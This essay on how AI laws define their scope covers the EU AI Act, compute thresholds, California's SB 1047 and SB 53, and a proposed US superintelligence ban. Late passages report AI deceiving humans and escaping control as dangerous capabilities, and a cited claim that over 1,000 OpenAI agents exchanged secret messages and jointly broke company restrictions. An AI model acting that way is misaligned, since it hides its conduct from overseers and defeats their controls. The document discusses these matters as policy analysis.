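Annex III of the AI Act is the best-known scope built from applications. It names eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and justice. A system is high-risk if it is used in one of these areas for a purpose specified there, according to *High-risk AI systems* by Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. Scoring exams and assessing creditworthiness are listed purposes, but use by a school or a bank isn't enough on its own.

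Schuett wanted the 2021 draft to distinguish between the techniques it listed, and his method seems to support two further changes. The draft could have used capabilities to narrow its broader entries, for example by treating systems that make decisions differently from those that give advice. It could also have tied individual duties to the properties that make them necessary, as Article 10 now does.

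Critics object that a fixed list regulates some uses too strictly and misses others. The Act classifies kinds of use as dangerous in advance, without looking at the individual system. A tool that finds duplicate files or improves the wording of a text can come under Annex III because of where people use it. The Act exempts systems that perform only a narrow procedural task, but the provider has to assess and document that the exemption applies. As for missed uses, Annex III covers the triage of emergency patients but has no general entry for hospital software. Even if the points table used to decide which patients a hospital calls in first counted as AI, it would probably not be on the list unless it was a medical device.

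Some of the critics' other examples are weaker. The Act does not apply to autonomous weapons and largely leaves self-driving cars to other laws, but legislators could have made those choices about scope with any kind of definition. The charge of over-regulation is also weaker if the exemption takes little time or money to claim, because a slightly broad list then does little harm.

A list of uses also has to be updated as new ones appear. The Commission reviews Annex III every year and can add uses without new legislation, but only within the eight existing areas (Ojanen, 2025, *Technology Neutrality as a Way to Future-Proof Regulation*). The Act's list of banned practices is harder to change. It had eight entries when the bans took effect in February 2025. According to the European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, the 2026 amendments added a ninth, on systems that generate sexual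 images of people without their consent, such as "nudification" apps. This ban has applied only since December 2026, long after such apps had become a known problem. Schuett expected application-based scopes to need "a moderate degree of legislative updating", and one new ban in under two years fits that.

His remedy, a broad statute with narrower rules that an authority can update, would be faster. Ojanen sees a drawback in this kind of flexibility, because it lets officials decide what the law covers without a parliamentary debate. The amendment on nudification apps was slow, but elected legislators voted on it.

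### Regulating conduct instead

If the use of a system matters more than its design, a law might not need to mention the system at all. Waller, a visiting fellow at the University of Bradford, argues in a post for public servants that regulation should concern things people do that may harm others, whatever technology they use. He compares AI to physics. The discovery that E = mc² did not concern lawmakers, but they took notice once people could use the energy from nuclear fission. He thinks that "AI" is likewise the name of a field of research, and that the EU's attempt to limit its list of risky uses with a technical definition was an unnecessary distraction.

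Raimond Dufour, Josje Koehof and two colleagues reached a similar conclusion. In *AI or More?*, published on Oxford Law Blogs, they complained that the EU's 2021 draft covered calculators and decision trees. They proposed broadening it to all technology rather than narrowing it, renaming it the "Technology Regulation", and making duties depend on the risk. The risk categories would then mostly determine which duties apply, so a legislator would have to write them as carefully as any other scope.

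Waller's view is attractive in the bank's case because a law that forbids lenders to refuse people for irrelevant reasons protects applicants whether a formula, a neural network or a prejudiced manager makes the decision. Such a law also cannot become outdated when developers change their methods. Casey and Lemley's advice to regulate "verbs, not nouns" is based on much the same idea.

But such a law may come too late. An applicant rarely learns why a bank refused her, so she may never complain. Many of the AI Act's duties are meant to prevent the harm by requiring the company that develops the software to test it and keep records before any bank buys it. Since this company doesn't refuse anyone a loan, a legislator would need a separate rule for it, such as a ban on selling untested lending software, and that rule would have to define "lending software". A rule about conduct can avoid defining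 an object only if it is addressed to the person who directly does the harm. Waller would generally not regulate innovations until they leave the laboratory. That suits lending software, but not risks that arise while developers are still building a system.

Waller's and Schuett's approaches are similar in practice. Waller wants regulators to start from the domain, such as medical diagnosis or policing, and ask how new methods change it and what harm could result. Schuett would do much the same and then write the result down as a definition. Schuett's version is more useful where a law has to bind developers, and Waller's where a ban on the harmful act already works.

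### Technology neutrality

A technology-neutral law regulates effects and leaves people free to choose their methods. An emissions trading system, for example, makes companies pay for the carbon dioxide they emit but does not prescribe how they should reduce it. In 2019 Schuett concluded that it seems impossible to define the scope of an AI law that is technology-neutral and also covers every sector. Naming a technique makes the law technology-specific, and naming an application makes it sector-specific. That leaves capabilities and the term "AI", and he thought definitions based on these would always be over-inclusive.

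The AI Act suggests that Schuett was too pessimistic. Its rules on uses extend from schools to border control, and Ojanen finds them largely technology-neutral. Schuett's argument holds for a single definition that has to cover everything, but Annex III avoids this problem by listing many sector-specific definitions. The resulting law covers many sectors, but it has gaps wherever the list does.

Ojanen's main finding concerns general-purpose models, which the Act's 2021 draft had not considered. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, it became clear that rules for specific uses did not suit systems with countless uses. Legislators added separate rules for the models themselves, although France, Germany and Italy initially objected that the Act should regulate applications, not technology. Ojanen judges that the Act would have been severely outdated without this departure from technology neutrality.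 He therefore doubts the common claim that technology-neutral laws cover too much and technology-specific laws too little. His evidence is one law, and he accepts that its resilience is so far only potential.

His result differs from that of the invented register, where naming a technique made the law miss more harmful systems, because the two laws join their elements differently. Schuett's multi-element scope requires both a listed use and a listed technique, so each condition narrows it. The EU's legislators kept the list of uses and added the models as an alternative, so a product can come under the Act's stricter rules through either. Adding an alternative can only widen a scope. Legislators should therefore join elements with "and" if they fear over-inclusion, or with "or" if they fear gaps. *AI Act* (2025), a briefing by the European Parliament's research service, describes the Act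 as now regulating AI systems by their risks and general-purpose models by their capabilities.

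## Setting the scope of laws on frontier models and superintelligence

General-purpose models surprised the EU's legislators, but in the 2021 text Schuett had already considered the more extreme case of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning future systems that match or exceed human performance in a wide range of cognitive tasks. He called the prospect of AGI speculative, but wanted to know whether his method would still work if legislators ever had to write a law on it.

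As with language models, applications are of little use for defining the scope of a law on AGI, because they could at most distinguish types of AGI, such as systems that answer questions and systems that carry out commands. Techniques probably matter a great deal to the risk, since how developers build a system affects how they can control it. But researchers disagreed about whether existing techniques could lead to AGI, and a law that named the wrong technique would fail to cover the systems it was meant to regulate. Schuett therefore expected the focus to shift to capabilities.

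Schuett worries about generality as a capability, because people might permanently lose their influence over the future to a system that surpassed them at everything. He doubts that anyone can define generality precisely enough for a law, so he suggests defining capabilities that could lead to AGI, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly builds or becomes better AI.

### Recursive self-improvement as a legal term

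Schuett defines recursive self-improvement as "an agent's ability to iteratively improve its own performance". Read literally, this covers any program that learns, including a chess program that practises against itself and a spam filter that adjusts whenever someone moves a message out of the junk folder. The filter gets better at recognising spam but not at improving itself, and the definition leaves out this second kind of improvement, which is what the word "recursive" adds.

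The definition also misses the case that now seems most likely, in which a model at an AI company writes code and runs experiments for its successor. On a strict reading, that model has not improved "its own" performance, because the successor is a different system. Schuett's wording is therefore both over-inclusive and under-inclusive.

A legislator could define the law's scope by "the ability to develop AI systems that are better than itself at developing AI systems". This excludes the spam filter and includes a model that builds its successor, but it is hard to apply. If engineers choose the experiments and the model runs them, it is unclear which of them developed the new system. An inspector also couldn't be certain that a model has the ability without letting it try, which the law would be meant to prevent. Schuett rated capabilities as practicable, but he was thinking of capabilities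 such as moving objects, which anyone can observe safely.

### Frontier models and dangerous capabilities

Two years later, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) proposed rules for the most advanced models then foreseeable. Schuett was one of its 24 authors, but according to a note in the paper, authorship does not imply agreement with every claim, so the proposal is not necessarily his own view.

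"Frontier AI Regulation" defines frontier models as highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Developers train foundation models on broad data and can adapt them to many tasks. The dangerous capabilities include helping a non-expert make a biological weapon and escaping human control through deception. The definition starts from a risk, as Schuett recommends, and requires both a kind of model and a capability.

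The word "could" makes the definition hard to use. The authors chose it because many of the duties they propose, such as assessing a model's risks, apply before anyone knows what the model can do. But to find out whether it must assess a model for dangerous capabilities, a company first has to judge how likely the model is to have them. The authors concede that the definition is too imprecise for a law. Some would have preferred to regulate any development aimed at novel and broad capabilities, because regulators could identify such projects without first judging the danger.

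An appendix repeats Schuett's six requirements for legal definitions and adds a seventh, that it should be possible to tell before a developer builds a model whether the law will apply to it. This requirement is sensible for a law that regulates development, but it is a reason against defining the law's scope by capabilities, which developers can usually measure only after training. It favours criteria based on what developers plan in advance, such as data and computing power.

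The definition deliberately leaves out narrow models, even dangerous ones. Anderljung and colleagues think more targeted laws should deal with these. They mention a drug-discovery system that researchers used to look for toxic molecules, which found more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons. But a legislature that passes only the frontier law will leave out this clear case of the risk it wants to reduce.

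### Why laws count computing power

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, such as additions and multiplications, that computers carry out to train a model. By a common rule of thumb, it is

training compute ≈ 6 × (number of parameters) × (number of training tokens)

where parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model and tokens are words or parts of words. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text needs about 3.6 × 10^25 operations. It is over a threshold of 10^25 and under one of 10^26.

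Legislators like compute thresholds because developers plan their compute carefully and can estimate it before training starts, and because more compute tends to produce more capable models. Anderljung and colleagues add that companies able to pay for 10^26 operations, which cost around $100 million or more in 2023, can usually afford to comply with safety rules.

The Institute for Law & AI compares compute with other criteria in *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*. Compute stands in for capability, which in turn stands in for risk, so a threshold can drift away from its purpose at either step. The comparison comes out roughly like this:

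| Criterion | When a developer knows the result | Ease of measurement | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Approximately, before training | Easy | Two steps removed from the risk |
| Capability | After training | Difficult | Tests capture broad abilities poorly |
| Risk | After training, if at all | Most difficult | Safety testing is still immature |

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which Donald Trump revoked in January 2025, used all three. Its general definition covered models that performed well at tasks posing a serious risk to security. But until officials had written technical conditions, companies had to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences was a thousand times lower, at 10^23, which is a simple way to cover some of the narrow but dangerous models that *Frontier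 AI Regulation* left out.

Compute thresholds also become outdated as training methods improve. If better methods halve the compute needed for a given level of performance every year, then three years after a legislature sets a threshold of 10^26 operations, a model trained with 1.25 × 10^25 operations will be as capable as the models the legislature wanted to cover, but the law will not apply to it. Anderljung and colleagues suggest lowering the threshold automatically as newer models do better on standard tests. Training compute also excludes the computing a model does while answering, which has become an important way to improve results.

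A threshold can also become too strict. In the 1990s, US export controls defined a supercomputer by its theoretical operations per second. Ordinary computers soon reached that speed, and the Clinton administration had to raise the limit repeatedly to protect American manufacturers. Later the measure itself became obsolete, and for several years the controls were ineffective at best. If AI chips keep getting cheaper, universities and small companies may likewise cross a compute threshold that legislators intended for a few large companies.

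The Institute for Law & AI also considers defining frontier models by how little regulators know about them. American chemicals law similarly treats any substance missing from an official inventory as new. Models would leave the category once regulators understood them, which would suit the idea of a frontier. But models can differ in many ways, and officials would have to decide which differences make a model unfamiliar.

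### Two versions of SB 1047

The way a law combines its criteria affects which models it covers, as two versions of California's SB 1047 show. The version that the state Senate passed in May 2024 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or with enough compute to be expected to perform as well as such a model would have in 2024. The final version dropped the performance alternative and required both more than 10^26 operations and a training cost above $100 million. It had a separate rule for modified versions of covered models.

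In 2024 the cost floor excluded almost nothing, because 10^26 operations already cost more than the floor. The difference would have appeared later, for example in a hypothetical year when 10^26 operations cost $30 million and better methods had made model A as capable as a 2024 model trained with 10^26 operations.

| Model | Operations | Training cost | May 2024 version | Final compute and cost tests |
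|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 × 10^25 | $15 million | Covered | Not covered |
| B | 2 × 10^26 | $60 million | Covered | Not covered |
| C | 10^27 | $300 million | Covered | Covered |

The final version allowed a state agency to change the compute threshold from 2027, but not the cost floor. Even if the agency had lowered the threshold to 10^25, the law would therefore not have covered model A or B. The legislature had protected cheap models from over-regulation but left a gap that only a new statute could close. If the danger comes from what a model can do, the May version had the better scope, though its test of performance was less precise.

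Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected partly to its scope, arguing that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the large, expensive ones it covered.

### The EU's rule on systemic risk

The AI Act has separate duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A model is in this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that they match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The Act presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations has such capabilities, but its provider can argue that the model poses no systemic risk. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, taking into account its size, training data, test results and number of users.

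This scope does fairly well on Schuett's requirements:

| Requirement | Does the EU's rule meet it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Not over-inclusive | Debatable | The threshold covers more ordinary models as compute gets cheaper, but providers can contest their inclusion |
| Not under-inclusive | Mostly | The Commission can add models below the threshold |
| Precise | Partly | The number is exact, but "high-impact capabilities" is not |
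| Understandable | Yes, for developers | They are the people who have to apply it |
| Practicable | Mostly | Developers can calculate compute, while outsiders have to estimate it |
| Flexible | Yes | The Commission can change the threshold and add benchmarks |

The presumption provides most of the precision and the designation most of the protection against gaps, so the two work better together than either would alone. The weak point is the definition of high-impact capabilities, because it compares a model with the most advanced models. A model that can help someone make a pathogen is just as dangerous after a rival releases a more advanced one, but it may no longer meet the definition. The presumption hides this problem by keeping older models in the class until the Commission raises the threshold.

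### Regulating large developers

After the veto, California passed a narrower law, SB 53, which has been in force since January 2026. It defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used for later modifications. All developers of such models must, among other things, publish information when they release one. Only "large frontier developers", which have more than $500 million in annual revenue including their affiliates' revenue, must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, uses the same revenue figure.

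The revenue test determines whom the law binds, so it belongs to the personal scope, which Schuett set aside as deserving its own paper. The test can matter more than the definition of the model. Suppose two companies each train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. One earns $600 million a year, while the other relies on investors' money and earns $40 million. Their models may be equally dangerous, but only the first company needs a framework. The test is under-inclusive by Schuett's standard, unless the law also aims to spare companies with little revenue.

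A test based on the developer has an advantage for risks that arise inside a company, such as theft of a model or careless use of it before release, because these depend on how the company works as a whole. Better algorithms also do not make a revenue threshold outdated. But revenue alone would also cover supermarkets and airlines, so SB 53 still needs a definition of "frontier model" to identify the right companies, though regulating developers makes the law less dependent on that definition.

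California's Department of Technology must review the definitions each year and recommend changes, which the legislature can adopt. This is slower than Schuett's idea of letting an authority update the details itself. At the federal level, his idea has also become riskier. In 2010 the US Department of Energy decided that "small electric motors" included motors of up to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that anything above 1 horsepower was not small, but a court deferred to the department because the statute was ambiguous and the department's reading was reasonable. The Supreme Court ended this kind of deference in *Loper Bright* in 2024. If Congress wants an agency to update a compute threshold, it should give the agency that power explicitly.

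### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that comes close to Schuett's suggestion for AGI. The bill, which has not become law, would ban superintelligence and its "precursor" traits. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, it defines superintelligence as a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or one that can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations until a new federal department set rules. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison.

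The compute threshold for the pause is as precise and practicable as the EU's. But the same number needs a stronger justification when used for a pause, because wrongly covering a model would stop its development, whereas under the EU's rules it mainly causes extra work.

The comparison with humans is vague, as Schuett expected any definition of generality to be. A court would have to decide whether "human" means an average person or the best expert, and how to count domains. An earlier summary by Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, was even broader and included systems that only match people across "a broad range" of domains or tasks. The definition based on disempowering humanity is much closer to the risk and covers few harmless systems, but nobody can safely test whether a system meets it.

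The precursor traits are meant to solve this by covering systems at an earlier stage. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists three: helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions. The last has the same fault as Schuett's definition, since a program that learns might be said to modify its own functions. Reason magazine quotes another trait from the bill, the ability to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. This wording is better than Schuett's because it excludes the spam filter and includes a model that works on its successor. But "greatly" has no baseline, and "automate" could mean doing one routine task or all of the research.

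In Reason in November 2026, Del Schlangen objected that AI already in use has the banned traits. The proposal would ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any one of the six listed traits, and its sponsors had said that today's models can automate research to build smarter AI. Schlangen also noted that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because the company used AI in its research.

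The sponsors might answer that they mean to cover such systems. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders), they argue that companies are already losing control. They describe an incident at OpenAI in which more than 1,000 AI agents got access to the internet, exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages and worked together to break the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover this. They also point out that OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had promised to stop or pause development if their models became too dangerous. If the aim is to halt progress towards superintelligence, covering today's leading models is not over-inclusive.

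That answer fits poorly with the rest of the bill, though. The sponsors proposed a temporary pause for advanced AI and a permanent ban for superintelligence. If the leading models already have a precursor trait, they fall under the ban, and the pause has much less effect. The vague wording also matters more because the bill, like the law in *Connally*, carries criminal penalties. According to Reason, these would apply to reckless as well as intentional violations. A researcher would therefore need to know fairly exactly when help with AI research becomes a banned capacity.

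Casar has since said that a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement should be a priority for the next Congress. According to Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, Representative Ro Khanna also planned a bill to ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist. A narrower aim makes it easier to judge which systems a law should cover, but the law's scope then depends on how it defines recursive self-improvement. The Sanders and Casar bill uses the term once and, according to Schlangen, never defines it.

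Legislators could make the definition easier to apply by regulating an activity. For example, they could forbid developers from letting AI systems design and train a successor unless a responsible employee has approved each training run. An inspector could check the company's records for these approvals, whereas a capability may remain hidden until someone uses it. Schuett's distinction between the object a law covers and the activity it regulates allows for such a rule. But a company might comply by having an employee approve every run without reading the plans, so legislators would also have to specify what the employee must check.
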